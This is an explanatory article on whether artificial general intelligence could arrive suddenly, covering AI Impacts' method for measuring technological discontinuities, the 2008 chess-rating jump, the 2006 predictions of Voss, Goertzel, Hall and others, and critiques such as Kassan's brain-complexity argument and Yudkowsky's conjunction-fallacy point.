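# Sudden breakthrough or gradual progress: whether artificial general intelligence could arrive within a short time

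## What counts as a sudden breakthrough and a short timeline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, and progress was slow for much of that time. Even so, some people have claimed at various times that AGI was only a few years away, or that it could arrive within a year. These claims raise the question of whether any field that has come only part of the way to a distant goal in fifty years can go the rest of the way in the next year.

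Plain extrapolation suggests that AGI cannot arrive soon. If fifty years of research covered a tenth of the way, the rest would take another 450 years at the same pace, and if they covered half, it would take another fifty. This calculation assumes that the total amount of work is known, which is not true of some problems. According to the research group AI Impacts, the time it took to prove mathematical conjectures that people now remember as notable follows an exponential distribution with a half-life of around 100 years. Under such a distribution, the chance of a proof in any one year is about 0.7 percent however long mathematicians have been trying, so fifty years without a proof does not rule one out next year.

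### AGI and timelines

A timeline is an estimate of when AGI arrives, given as a date or a range of dates. A short timeline puts it within a few years. Because most careful estimates are ranges, people with very different beliefs can agree that AGI "could" arrive within a year. One person may give that outcome a 5 percent chance and expect to wait thirty years, while another thinks it more likely than not. Evidence can refute the second view without affecting the first.

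The date also depends on the definition of AGI. Under a loose definition, a system is general if it can make a passable attempt at any intellectual task a user describes in ordinary words. Under a demanding one, it must do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as professionals. The language models of late 2022 were nowhere near the demanding definition, but they arguably met the loose one, at least when a user gave them an open-ended goal and let them delegate parts of the work to copies of themselves.

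The gap between AI matching human beginners at a task and surpassing the best humans is hard to know in advance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs played at beginner level roughly from the start, but took about 49 more years to become superhuman. A prediction in the 1950s that computers would soon "play chess like people" was therefore right if it meant beginners, but early by about half a century if it meant the best players. The gap may be much narrower for other kinds of work. Still, two forecasters who agree about which machines will be built and when can give AGI dates decades apart if they have different human levels in mind.

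### Soon, suddenly, and fast afterwards

People who discuss the arrival of AGI often treat three claims as one: that AGI will come soon, that progress will jump on the way to it, and that progress will be very fast once it exists. A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance well above the extrapolated trend. Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, as some hypothetical futures show.

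AGI could arrive soon, arrive through a sudden jump, or be followed by rapid progress, and each of these could happen without the other two. In one case, AI systems improve along present trends, reach AGI in 2030, and continue at much the same pace because further gains need new chip factories and long experiments. AGI then arrives soon, but without a jump or rapid progress afterwards. In a second case, AI remains a minor technology until 2075, when one laboratory finds an idea worth forty years of ordinary progress. This is a sudden jump, but it comes late, and progress afterwards is slow because the resulting AGI needs most of the world's computers to run and its makers spend decades on modest refinements. In a third case, AI improves steadily until it reaches AGI in 2090, and progress speeds up only afterwards, when copies of the new system take over scientific research. *Preparing for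 the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers how AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) gives separate names to the claims about a jump to AGI and about rapid progress after it. Sudden emergence is the hypothesis that AI systems have little impact until a jump produces AGI. Explosive aftermath is the hypothesis that, once AGI exists, AI systems improve extremely rapidly to superintelligence, meaning ability far above that of humans. In Issawiki, a wiki that covers terms from this debate, the entry *Sudden emergence* describes the idea as "a discontinuity to (rather than from) AGI", and the entry *Explosive aftermath* describes a discontinuity from AGI rather than to it. According to the wiki, someone who speaks of a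 "hard takeoff" may mean either, and listeners often cannot tell which. Neither of Garfinkel's terms specifies a date, so someone who believes in sudden emergence may expect it next year or in 2150.

The word takeoff is also confusing, because many writers use it to cover the approach to AGI too. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a dispute between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, describes a slow takeoff as leaving time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to bring in governments, and a fast one as coming with little warning. The chance to test such systems comes before AGI exists, so the essay's contrast between slow and fast is partly about emergence.

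### How to measure a jump

"Sudden" also needs a measure, because nearly every invention surprises someone. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page first published in February 2018, measures a discontinuity by how many years progress at the old pace would have taken to bring the same improvement. The group is interested partly for strategic reasons, since a large jump on the way to AGI would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

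AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure as of December 2019. The researcher chooses something to measure and collects the best value that anyone had reached at each date. For each new point the researcher then judges what the trend had been up to then, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and from which year it ran. The yearly rate is the average progress between the first and last points of that stretch. What remains is a short sum:

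size of the jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly rate − years elapsed

In an example from AI Impacts, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The trend predicted 610, so the excess is 190 units, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts calls this a discontinuity of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses logarithms, so a year of progress is a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

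Subtracting the elapsed years means that if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in an afternoon, the size of the discontinuity is zero. The jump would astonish everyone present, but it would only bring the field back to its previous trend.

AI Impacts also doesn't count the step from nothing to something as a discontinuity, because that would make every new product an infinitely large one. The number of AGI systems will go from zero to one on some day even if the work behind it is gradual, just as the number of scooters of a given brand does on the first day of production.

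### The chess ratings

Computer chess provides a well-documented example of a small jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played programs against one another and rated them on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. The top rating on its list rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, an average gain of 57 points a year. It then rose 303 points in one year, reaching 3238 at the end of 2008.

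In 2018, AI Impacts reported that a jump it dated to 2007 was worth a "bit over five years" of progress, which matches the 5.3 obtained by dividing 303 by 57. *Historic trends in chess AI*, which AI Impacts published in February 2020, lists what appears to be the same jump as a four-year discontinuity in 2008. The later method subtracts the year that passed, giving 4.3, which probably explains the difference.

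Part of the rise came from faster computers rather than better chess programs. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, noted that in 2008 the SSDF switched to test computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program on the list by 120 points. The new leader, Deep Rybka 3, appeared at the same time. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also rose steeply around then, so Grace concluded that the new program and the new computers had each produced a large jump.

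One can therefore count the whole rise or only the 183 points left after removing the average gain from new computers. One can also choose where the earlier trend begins. From 2001 to 2007 the leading programs all ran on the same type of processor, and the top rating rose by only 38 points a year. These choices give four answers from one set of ratings:

| Earlier trend | Rise counted | Size of the jump |
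|---|---|---|
| 1984–2007, 57 points a year | all 303 points | 4.3 years |
| 1984–2007, 57 points a year | 183 points, without the new computers | 2.2 years |
| 2001–2007, 38 points a year | all 303 points | 7.0 years |
| 2001–2007, 38 points a year | 183 points, without the new computers | 3.9 years |

The fairest comparisons match the full rise with the long trend, because that trend includes many changes of computer, and the reduced rise with the short trend, because that trend comes from one type of processor. The results are 4.3 and 3.9 years, both well below the ten-year threshold at which AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial.

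A jump can be a poor guide to the speed of later progress. After this one, the top rating hardly moved for several years, and at the end of 2012 it was 3221, within a few points of what the trend from 1984 to 2007 would have predicted. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the SSDF ratings between 1984 and 2018. Those ratings cover programs on standard computers, not IBM's special machine, but they suggest that a historic victory can happen during a period of ordinary progress.

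### Other measures, other curves

The choices change the answer by a few years in chess, but by centuries in several cases in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if one extends the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships along an exponential curve. If one extends the same records along a hyperbolic curve, on which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, the ship was 11 to 13 years ahead.

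Whether the Eiffel Tower counts as a sudden breakthrough depends on the measure. It was about 10,000 years ahead of the previous trend for the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structures still existing at the time. The first figure is so large because the all-time record had barely risen since the pyramids, so calculating it meant dividing by a yearly rate close to zero. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive, but they may have been no advance in energy per unit of cost. AI Impacts calls the evidence on cost weak.

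One possible general reason why technical measures jump more readily than measures of value is that manufacturers will spend more to reach a technical threshold that makes a product much more useful. AI Impacts imagines that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would not, because buyers would pay so much for the new gun. The group presents this as theory and does not know how well the historical record supports it.

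AI has no agreed measure of distance to AGI, so whether progress looks sudden can depend on the measure used. Scores on a reasoning test could leap in a year when firms' revenue from AI grows at its usual rate, or the reverse. A claim that progress has jumped or will jump means little without a stated measure and its earlier trend.

### Three routes to a sudden arrival

Even if AI has progressed slowly, it could still reach artificial general intelligence within a year in one of three ways. The field may be missing a single insight that is simple enough for one group to find and would solve most of the remaining problems. It may instead be near a threshold, where a steady increase in something such as compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system) greatly changes what the systems can do, much as steadily improving boats eventually bring the next island within reach.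 Or AI systems may begin to do AI research themselves, so that each improvement speeds up the next, which is called an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts observes that this feedback would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only slightly faster than the one before, but that people living through it would find it hard to tell the difference if the growth rate rose far enough and quickly enough.

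## The claims of 2006 that human-level AI was a few years away

In 2006 several people who were building AGI, or who followed the attempts closely, argued that it might be less than ten years away. They belonged to a small group at the edge of AI research. Ben Goertzel, one of the group's organisers, led an AGI project at the software company Novamente. Goertzel (2007) estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference were interested in discussing human-level general intelligence. He called this progress, because five years earlier the main AI conferences had held no workshops or special sessions on the subject.

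### The AGI community

The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), a non-profit, held its first workshop on 20 and 21 May 2006 in North Bethesda, Maryland, near Washington. Its director, Bruce Klein, was also president of Novamente. AGIRI stated that the field was "poised to make a transition" from programs specialised in one kind of problem to general intelligence, according to KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006). The speakers included university researchers, an IBM engineer and people from small companies. Goertzel thought it was probably the first large meeting of academic AI researchers and "radical futurists". He found little difference between the two groups, because many of the academics were more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work.

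A week earlier, Stanford University had hosted a Singularity Summit. The singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than people would begin to change the world faster than people could follow. The blogger LaBlogga (2006) wrote about both events in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, complaining that most of the researchers worked alone, shared no vocabulary and preferred theory to action, even after decades of work. LaBlogga recommended regular workshops, open-source projects and a technology roadmap.

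Goertzel and the computer scientist Pei Wang edited the workshop's proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*. One chapter collects about 70 definitions of intelligence, which supports the complaint about vocabulary. In the preface, Goertzel wrote that nobody had yet created a program with even roughly human-level general intelligence, and that it was still hard to predict objectively how near the goal was. He was nevertheless optimistic. An earlier volume, mostly written in 2002 and 2003, had contained mathematical theory and early project descriptions, while the new one reported some experiments. He expected another volume in two or three years to look dramatically more advanced.

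Between meetings, the discussion continued by email. AGIRI ran two mailing lists, called "agi" and "singularity", and many of the same people wrote to SL4, another list about the singularity, to which Eliezer Yudkowsky often contributed. Opinions on how much work remained varied widely. On the "singularity" list, Mahoney (2006) estimated in *Counter-argument* that the necessary "program" would probably have a complexity of about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, not counting anything it would learn. He agreed with critics that hand-written reasoning rules had failed, and said that AI needed machine learning and a rich source of data. Yudkowsky (2006), impatient with the dates people proposed, wrote in *Re: Anti-singularity spam* that it would be easier to build an AI than to stop people from trying to predict when one would arrive.

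### No technology left to invent

Peter Voss, whose company was developing AGI, made one of the most confident predictions. Early in 2006, Voss (2006) said that "no fundamental technology still needs to be invented" and that he was convinced AGI would arrive in less than ten years. His company projected that it would take three to six years, arriving between 2009 and 2012. He did not make either prediction conditional on funding or further discoveries.

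In a 2007 talk, Voss again predicted AGI in less than ten years and probably less than five, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. He argued that other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. Most of the list's other forecasts from that period are based on trends in computer hardware and give later dates. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted 2029 in a book published in 2005.

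If Voss was right that all the parts existed, the remaining work was to choose the right ones and fit them together, and a small company might do that in a few years. Outsiders had no good way to check his claim, because a list of known techniques does not show that they are sufficient, and only a working system would have been convincing proof. His company's projection was therefore mainly evidence of its staff's confidence in their own design.

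Voss also expected a "firm take-off", in which an AI able to learn and improve itself would bring about the singularity over a period of months. Some people thought this would happen within 24 hours, while others expected it to take 20 to 50 years. Voss accepted that practical limits would constrain how fast people could build hardware and redesign systems, but thought the change would still be much faster than society or the law could adapt to. He also believed that nobody could prevent it, because too many people around the world already had the essential knowledge.

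Voss therefore expected AGI to come soon and then develop rapidly. His forecast also amounted to sudden emergence, even though he thought no great discovery was missing. The AI systems of 2006 had little effect on most people's lives, and he expected the next important step to be a machine that could do general intellectual work.

The company's projection expired in 2012, and the ten-year limit passed in early 2016. Neither Voss nor anyone else had built AGI by then. He had attached no conditions to these predictions, so they simply failed, as did the 2007 version by 2017.

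### Ten years, with enough money

Goertzel gave several dates, all conditional. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", which implied 2016. In another talk, probably from later that year, Goertzel (2007) distinguished two ways of reaching AGI. Researchers could learn how the brain works and imitate its processes, but he thought they understood almost nothing about higher thought and expected this approach to take until around 2040. They could also design a mind with the methods of computer science, taking only inspiration from psychology. He proposed 2020 for this second approach if funders made a concerted effort, which he said they were not yet making. He said his own project might reach AGI in five years, by about 2011, if it got enough money "and everything went right".

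He did not claim much precision. He told his audience that he had no time to explain his reasoning, that the date would seem to come out of a hat, and that 2020 had "a nice ring to it". He also said that predicting what will happen is much easier than predicting when, and that even Microsoft could not estimate how long the next version of Windows would take.

Goertzel considered the computer science approach faster but riskier than copying the brain. A sufficiently good copy of a brain should be intelligent, because brains are, whereas a new design might fail. The 2020 date for AGI therefore assumed that some design would work. A full forecast would also have included the probability that none would.

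His design, also called Novamente, was a large program that combined several methods of learning and reasoning, in the hope that together they would produce a general intelligence that none of them had alone. One component used probabilistic logic to draw conclusions from uncertain information. Another developed small programs through a process modelled on evolution, and a third allocated the system's limited attention. Goertzel's team planned to raise the system like a child. The system controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated 3D world, where a human teacher controlled a second figure and could talk to the system in a chat window. He chose a simulation over a physical robot because it cost less and suited a team scattered over several countries.

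In 2006 the lessons were still very simple. The teacher played fetch with the system, or hid an object to see whether it remembered that the object still existed. *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* reports on the fetch experiments, in which the system learned the game through repeated partial rewards. The researchers used only the logic component and a simple program that found patterns in what the figure perceived. They left out the evolutionary learning and the attention system to test the logic on its own. The experiments therefore could not show whether the components would work together as Goertzel hoped. Another chapter describes how the finished system should behave in a series of Easter egg hunts, and presents this as speculation about processes the team had not finished building.

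Goertzel estimated that the program was about 40 percent complete. It had been a spare-time project since 2001, and three people had only recently begun to work on it full time. At the earlier pace, the remaining 60 percent would have taken roughly another eight years. Even the finished program might not have been AGI, because nobody knew whether the design was right. His team had sold some components to government agencies for analysing data and language, but none of these agencies wanted to pay for the general system.

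*AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!* (SFAM, 2006), a blog post from June of that year, repeated more detailed milestones from the company's project plan, taken from another website. Novamente expected to reach human-level AI in six years with proper funding. It planned to have an "infant" learning in a simulated world by 2006 or 2007 and the equivalent of a young child by 2009 at the latest. By 2014, its latest estimate, the system would reason abstractly and communicate in complex English. A strongly self-modifying AI, which could rewrite much of itself, might come as early as 2010. SFAM wished the company well but wondered whether others would agree if it announced success.

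Observers can judge progress on a plan with milestones before its final date. The fetch experiments show that the team had at least begun the infant stage, but three years later there was little sign that it had reached the young-child stage. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) heard Goertzel say at that year's Singularity Summit that he now had seven years left, which kept his ten-year deadline at 2016. Goertzel used the virtual world Second Life to illustrate the ambiguity of ordinary language, which the reporter called a basic problem that AI researchers had failed to solve since the field began. He ended by telling the audience that the work needed money and programmers.

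None of Goertzel's dates came true. He could fairly reply that his funding condition was never met, at least for his own project, which was still short of money in 2009. Investors did eventually put enormous sums into AGI research, but they funded companies that trained large neural networks, a different approach from Novamente's. His date of 2020 was not far off under a loose definition of AGI, which the language models of late 2022 arguably met, though those models did not use Goertzel's kind of design.

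Goertzel later gave a similar estimate in Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. He said that nobody had yet created human-level AGI or had solid knowledge of when it would come, but that three to eight years seemed quite plausible to him. If the headline's 2027 is the near end of that range, the far end is 2032. His earlier failed predictions are a reason to doubt his judgement of dates, but they do not show that the new estimate is wrong, since AI systems had changed greatly in the meantime.

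He was better at predicting the future of the field itself. In the talk published in 2007, he expected research on general intelligence to revive within 5 to 15 years. The founders of DeepMind (2010) and OpenAI (2015) made AGI their stated goal, and both companies became leading AI developers.

### Enough hardware already

In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (March 2006), J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, compared the computing power that a human-level machine would need with what a large buyer could afford. He measured this power in teraops, or trillions of operations per second.

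Kurzweil had estimated that such a machine needed 10,000 teraops. Others, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, gave figures of 10 to 100 teraops, a hundred to a thousand times lower. According to Hall, the estimates differed because Kurzweil assumed that a computer would have to simulate the brain in some detail, while Moravec assumed that special-purpose algorithms could do the same work with less computation. Hall therefore took 10 to 10,000 teraops as the plausible range.

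Hall then assumed that the computing power available at a given price would keep growing a thousandfold every ten years, or about double every year. By his figures, $1,000 bought 0.001 teraops in 2000 and would buy 1 teraops in 2010. But he thought a machine that made good decisions would be worth at least a million dollars to a company, which would buy a thousand times as much computing power as $1,000.

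His figures do not include 2006, but they follow a simple formula:

teraops for a million dollars = 1,000^((year − 2000) ÷ 10)

For 2006 the exponent is 0.6, which gives about 63 teraops.

| Year | $1,000 buys | $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.001 teraops | 1 teraop |
| 2006 (calculated) | 0.06 teraops | 63 teraops |
| 2010 | 1 teraop | 1,000 teraops |
| 2020 | 1,000 teraops | 1,000,000 teraops |

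A million-dollar computer in 2006 thus had about six times the processing power required by the lowest estimate, but less than a hundredth of that required by Kurzweil's. On the same curve, a million dollars would have bought enough power for the lowest estimate in 2003 and for the highest in 2013, while $1,000 would have bought enough in 2013 and 2023, respectively. Hall concluded that computers were already powerful enough for AI based on sophisticated algorithms, and wrote, "We only need to know how to program it."

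Most of the difficulty lay in that last condition. The low hardware estimate holds only if somebody has found efficient algorithms for what the brain does, and in 2006 nobody had. Without them, a developer would need something closer to Kurzweil's 10,000 teraops and enough knowledge of the brain to simulate it. Because the amount of hardware needed depends on the program, the calculation does not show that the hardware was ready and only the program was missing.

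Hall gave reasons for thinking the program might be near. Computers had beaten Kasparov at chess, proved a theorem that had defeated mathematicians and driven vehicles 100 miles off-road. In his view, existing techniques could produce an expert program for any well-defined field. Neuroscientists could watch a single neuron fire in real time, and had built working models of several of the brain's functional blocks, which he thought numbered only a few hundred. The remaining task was to write a program that could learn and extend itself. Hall said the breakthroughs for this "easily could happen in the next decade", although he found it hard to judge how close they were.

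He compared the doubters to scientists who, he said, still thought powered flight was impossible for several years after the Wright brothers had flown. The comparison shows that experts can overlook an existing invention, but it gives little reason to expect a new one soon, since people have also waited a long time for inventions that seemed close.

Hall's claim was more modest than Voss's. He said that runaway AI might well come within a decade and that it would be foolish to rule it out. Its absence by 2016 therefore does not refute him, but it does count against the idea that computing power was the main obstacle. By Hall's figures, a large company could have afforded enough computing power from 2013, even by Kurzweil's estimate of how much was needed, and AGI did not follow at once.

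### The panel on bottlenecks

At the end of the May workshop, eight of the speakers discussed what was holding AGI back and how soon it would come. They included Goertzel, Wang, Sam Adams of IBM, and Steve Grand, who worked on artificial life. *Panel Discussion* (Franklin, de Garis and colleagues, 2006) is an edited record of the conversation, published in the proceedings. A separate panel, which included Yudkowsky, discussed how to make AGI responsible.

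A blogger who had studied AI at university summarised a video of the first panel in *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?*. The obstacles the panellists named included too little funding and too few people working in the field. Much of the research dealt with "toy" problems that failed to impress investors, and existing programming languages were cumbersome.

Money could help with all of these, but the panellists also named deeper problems. They thought a system able to generalise as widely as a person would be inherently complex, and hard to test one step at a time if its intelligence emerged only from the interaction of many parts. The field was split between very different approaches and lacked common terms. Some panellists doubted whether researchers knew what they were trying to build.

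Some panellists expected AGI within the next decade, and others towards the end of the century. The blogger did not record who gave which date, so it is unclear whether those who blamed funding also gave the early ones. The panellists had spent years on the problem and had just listened to each other's work for two days, yet their dates differed by more than seventy years. Voss's certainty was therefore not the common view even among people who took AGI seriously.

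When someone asked whether the field had become a science, the only panellist to answer said it had always been an engineering discipline. Engineers can usually estimate how long a project will take from similar past projects, but nobody had ever built an AGI.

### Predictions for 2006 itself

A few people had expected the singularity by 2006. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who designed data communications equipment, predicted in 1996 that it would happen within ten years. In *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Clemmensen (2001) repeated that it would come no later than 2006 and recalled having advised another member to disregard any prediction made more than a year in advance.

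In *Re: We're stuck with each other*, Clemmensen (2002) called the date arbitrary but still defended it. He offered two models of how the singularity might arrive. In the first, change was exponential, and most people would not notice the evidence until shortly before the singularity. In the second, which he compared to a phase change, the world was gradually accumulating the resources for a superintelligence, above all computing power. A single breakthrough was still needed, but it became smaller as those resources grew. Eventually an individual or a small group could make it without warning.

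This is an early version of the argument that a field can seem far from its goal and still reach it within a year. It combines a missing insight with steadily improving hardware. Its weakness is that it fits almost any year. Because Clemmensen expected no warning, the lack of visible progress in 2005 was not evidence against a singularity in 2006, and the argument gave no more reason to expect one in 2006 than in 2036.

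Clemmensen also claimed that people who changed their predictions always moved them earlier. Three days before, for example, a member of the same list had found a year-old estimate of 2008 to 2025 in the archives. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: When Singularity?* with a new range of 2005 to 2020 and called 2008 to 2015 more likely. The dates both men gave passed without a singularity.

The amateur programmer Arthur T. Murray, writing as Mentifex (2002), went further in *Announcing AI Singularity* and told readers that they were already living through the singularity, though it was hard to see. The program he offered as evidence had a built-in vocabulary of 36 English words. He later claimed, in *User Manual of MindForth Artificial Intelligence for Robots*, that his program Mind.Forth had become a genuine artificial intelligence through "a sudden AI breakthrough" on 7 June 2006, although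 it was not complete until January 2008.

The breakthrough was an adjustment to how Mind.Forth chose words. The program stored concepts with links between them, and activating one concept partly activated those linked to it. After the change, activity from the subject and verb of a sentence combined to select a suitable object, so the program produced fewer meaningless sentences. *Forth and AI revisited*, a 2004 article in a programming journal, had already described the program as able to understand subject-verb-object sentences and connect new information with older memories.

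Murray's claim was much easier to check than those of Voss or Goertzel, because he gave the program away and invited readers to judge for themselves. He called its thinking "very primitive indeed". A user could type in simple statements one at a time and then ask about them, but the program lost everything it had learned when the user switched it off.

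## How those claims were judged from 2006 to 2009

Some critics of the forecasts by Voss, Goertzel and Kurzweil thought the brain was too complex to reproduce, some distrusted detailed predictions in general, and others pointed to fifty years of slow progress. The replies came mostly from people on the same mailing lists, though a few exchanges reached magazines and academic journals. Neither side could measure how far AI still had to go, so they argued from comparisons with brains, software projects, nuclear reactors and aeroplanes.

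### The size of the brain's program

In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article in Skeptic magazine, the computer scientist Peter Kassan argued that nobody could write a program as complex as the brain. He estimated that the human cerebral cortex has a thousand trillion (10^15) synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse needed only one line of code, the program would be about 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which reportedly had 40 million lines. Larger software projects fail more often, so he considered the chance of finishing this one effectively zero. He also estimated that the program would contain about 20 trillion errors.

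Kassan accepted that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data for each neuron and synapse. But he called the distinction between program and data unimportant, and his calculation depends on ignoring it. Programmers have to write code, whereas a machine can record data or learn it. A film on a DVD takes up tens of billions of bits that nobody typed in, and the software that plays it is short.

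In October 2006 a member of the "singularity" mailing list asked for arguments that no singularity would happen this century, and another member posted a link to the article. In his reply, Matt Mahoney estimated that AI needed a program of only about a million bits. He reasoned that the brain's program cannot be larger than the DNA that describes it. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, each carrying two bits, which gives at most six billion bits. He thought the true figure was probably closer to a million, because about 98 percent of DNA does not code for proteins, some of it is repetition, and most of the rest serves other parts of the body.

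Mahoney mistakenly thought Kassan had counted a line of code for each of 10^11 neurons. Kassan had counted synapses, which makes the correct figure 10,000 times larger, but Mahoney's reply works equally well against it because DNA cannot hold either number of separate instructions.

The limit of 6 × 10^9 bits is sound for the information a person inherits through DNA. However, DNA works only inside a living cell, and building a brain depends heavily on the cell's chemistry. A programmer would have to supply some substitute for that chemistry. The lower figure is a guess, because Mahoney gave no calculation for reducing 120 million bits (2% of 6 × 10^9) by another factor of 120.

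A short program can also be very hard to find. There are 2^1,000,000 possible programs of a million bits, far too many to try, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain. So although Mahoney had a good answer to the claim that the program would be too long to write, it could not be used to predict when somebody would write it.

The two men also disagreed about how much data a model would need for each synapse. Kassan thought it would need at least ten thousand numbers, because real synapses differ in their timing and chemistry. Mahoney replied that a synapse stores only about one bit in the Hopfield model, a simple mathematical model of memory. He added that networks of neurons use feedback to keep working despite noise and damage. He compared modelling every detail of a synapse to simulating a computer transistor by transistor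 just to run its software.

Mahoney cited an estimate that a person's long-term memory holds about 10^9 bits, and noted that a lifetime of reading gives a similar figure. At one bit per character, a person would have to read roughly 10,000 words a day for fifty years to take in that much.

Kassan's best evidence was that nobody had produced a computer model of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* after some forty years of study. The worm has just over 300 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and biologists had already mapped its entire nervous system. This was a serious problem for Kurzweil's expectation that AI would come from copying the human brain. It mattered less to Voss and Goertzel, who were designing minds without copying the brain.

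Kassan argued against designs like theirs by pointing to the difficulty of language. Suppose a committee refuses a group a parade permit "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the committee, but it would mean the group if "feared" were changed to "advocated". A program needs some knowledge of committees and marches to work out which is meant. The Cyc project had been trying since 1984 to enter such everyday knowledge by hand. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, had predicted that the system would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001, but it did not.

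Cyc's failure was good evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but a program might still learn the same things from text. Language models now do this and usually interpret such sentences correctly. *Chatbots and the Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence*, published years later in Skeptic, the same magazine as Kassan's article, attributes chatbots to neural networks of unprecedented size that processed enormous samples of language. The complexity is in the data, as Kassan had thought possible, and engineers did not have to write it line by line.

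### The conjunction fallacy

Yudkowsky complained that AI predictions contained too much detail. In May 2006, on the SL4 mailing list, he accused Kurzweil of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a description of an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second answer. It cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols, for any two events A and B:

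P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that this would happen and that Russia would invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although its question required both events. The invasion gave a cause for the break in relations, which made the story more convincing.

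People still make this mistake when money is involved. In another experiment, they could win $25 by betting on a sequence of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Sixty-five percent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without the first green. The longer sequence looked more typical of a mostly green die, but it was only two-thirds as likely because it required one more green roll.

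Yudkowsky applied the rule to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The chance that someone will create AI by any method must be at least as high as the chance that someone will create it by copying the brain. Each added detail about brain scans or medical nanotechnology gives the prediction another way to fail. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 35 percent.

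This criticism is weaker than it may seem, as Yudkowsky admitted. A physics textbook also contains a great many details that are mostly true. To show that Kurzweil was wrong, a critic would have to argue against particular details, which Yudkowsky did not do. He thought Kurzweil's general predictions were probable when stated vaguely, and he disputed the predicted route rather than the date of 2029.

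For dates, the same rule means that AGI by 2029 cannot be more probable than AGI by 2050, since any future with AGI by 2029 also has it by 2050. But the rule only puts the forecasts in order, so both could be 95 percent likely, or both 2 percent likely.

The criticism also applied to Yudkowsky's own past. By 2006 he no longer stood by predictions such as his 2002 estimate that the singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2020. He wrote that he had learned about this research in 2003 and had then had to throw out all his earlier work on the future and start again.

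### The Chicago atomic pile

Yudkowsky often met people who took the slow pace of AI research as a reason to doubt that AI could improve suddenly. In a draft book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2007) answered them with the history of the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team started a nuclear chain reaction in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

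The reactor was a stack, or pile, of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other uranium atoms. The outcome depends on the neutron multiplication factor, k. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) defines it as the number of neutrons in one generation of fissions divided by the number in the generation before. If k is less than 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. One starting neutron then leads to a limited total:

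total neutrons = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99, and about 1,667 when k is 0.9994. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially until something stops it.

On 2 December 1942 the team gradually withdrew the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. At each step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as Fermi expected. At 3:25 in the afternoon, he ordered them to pull the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing, which it did. The value of k was now 1.0006. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings multiplied it by about 16,000.

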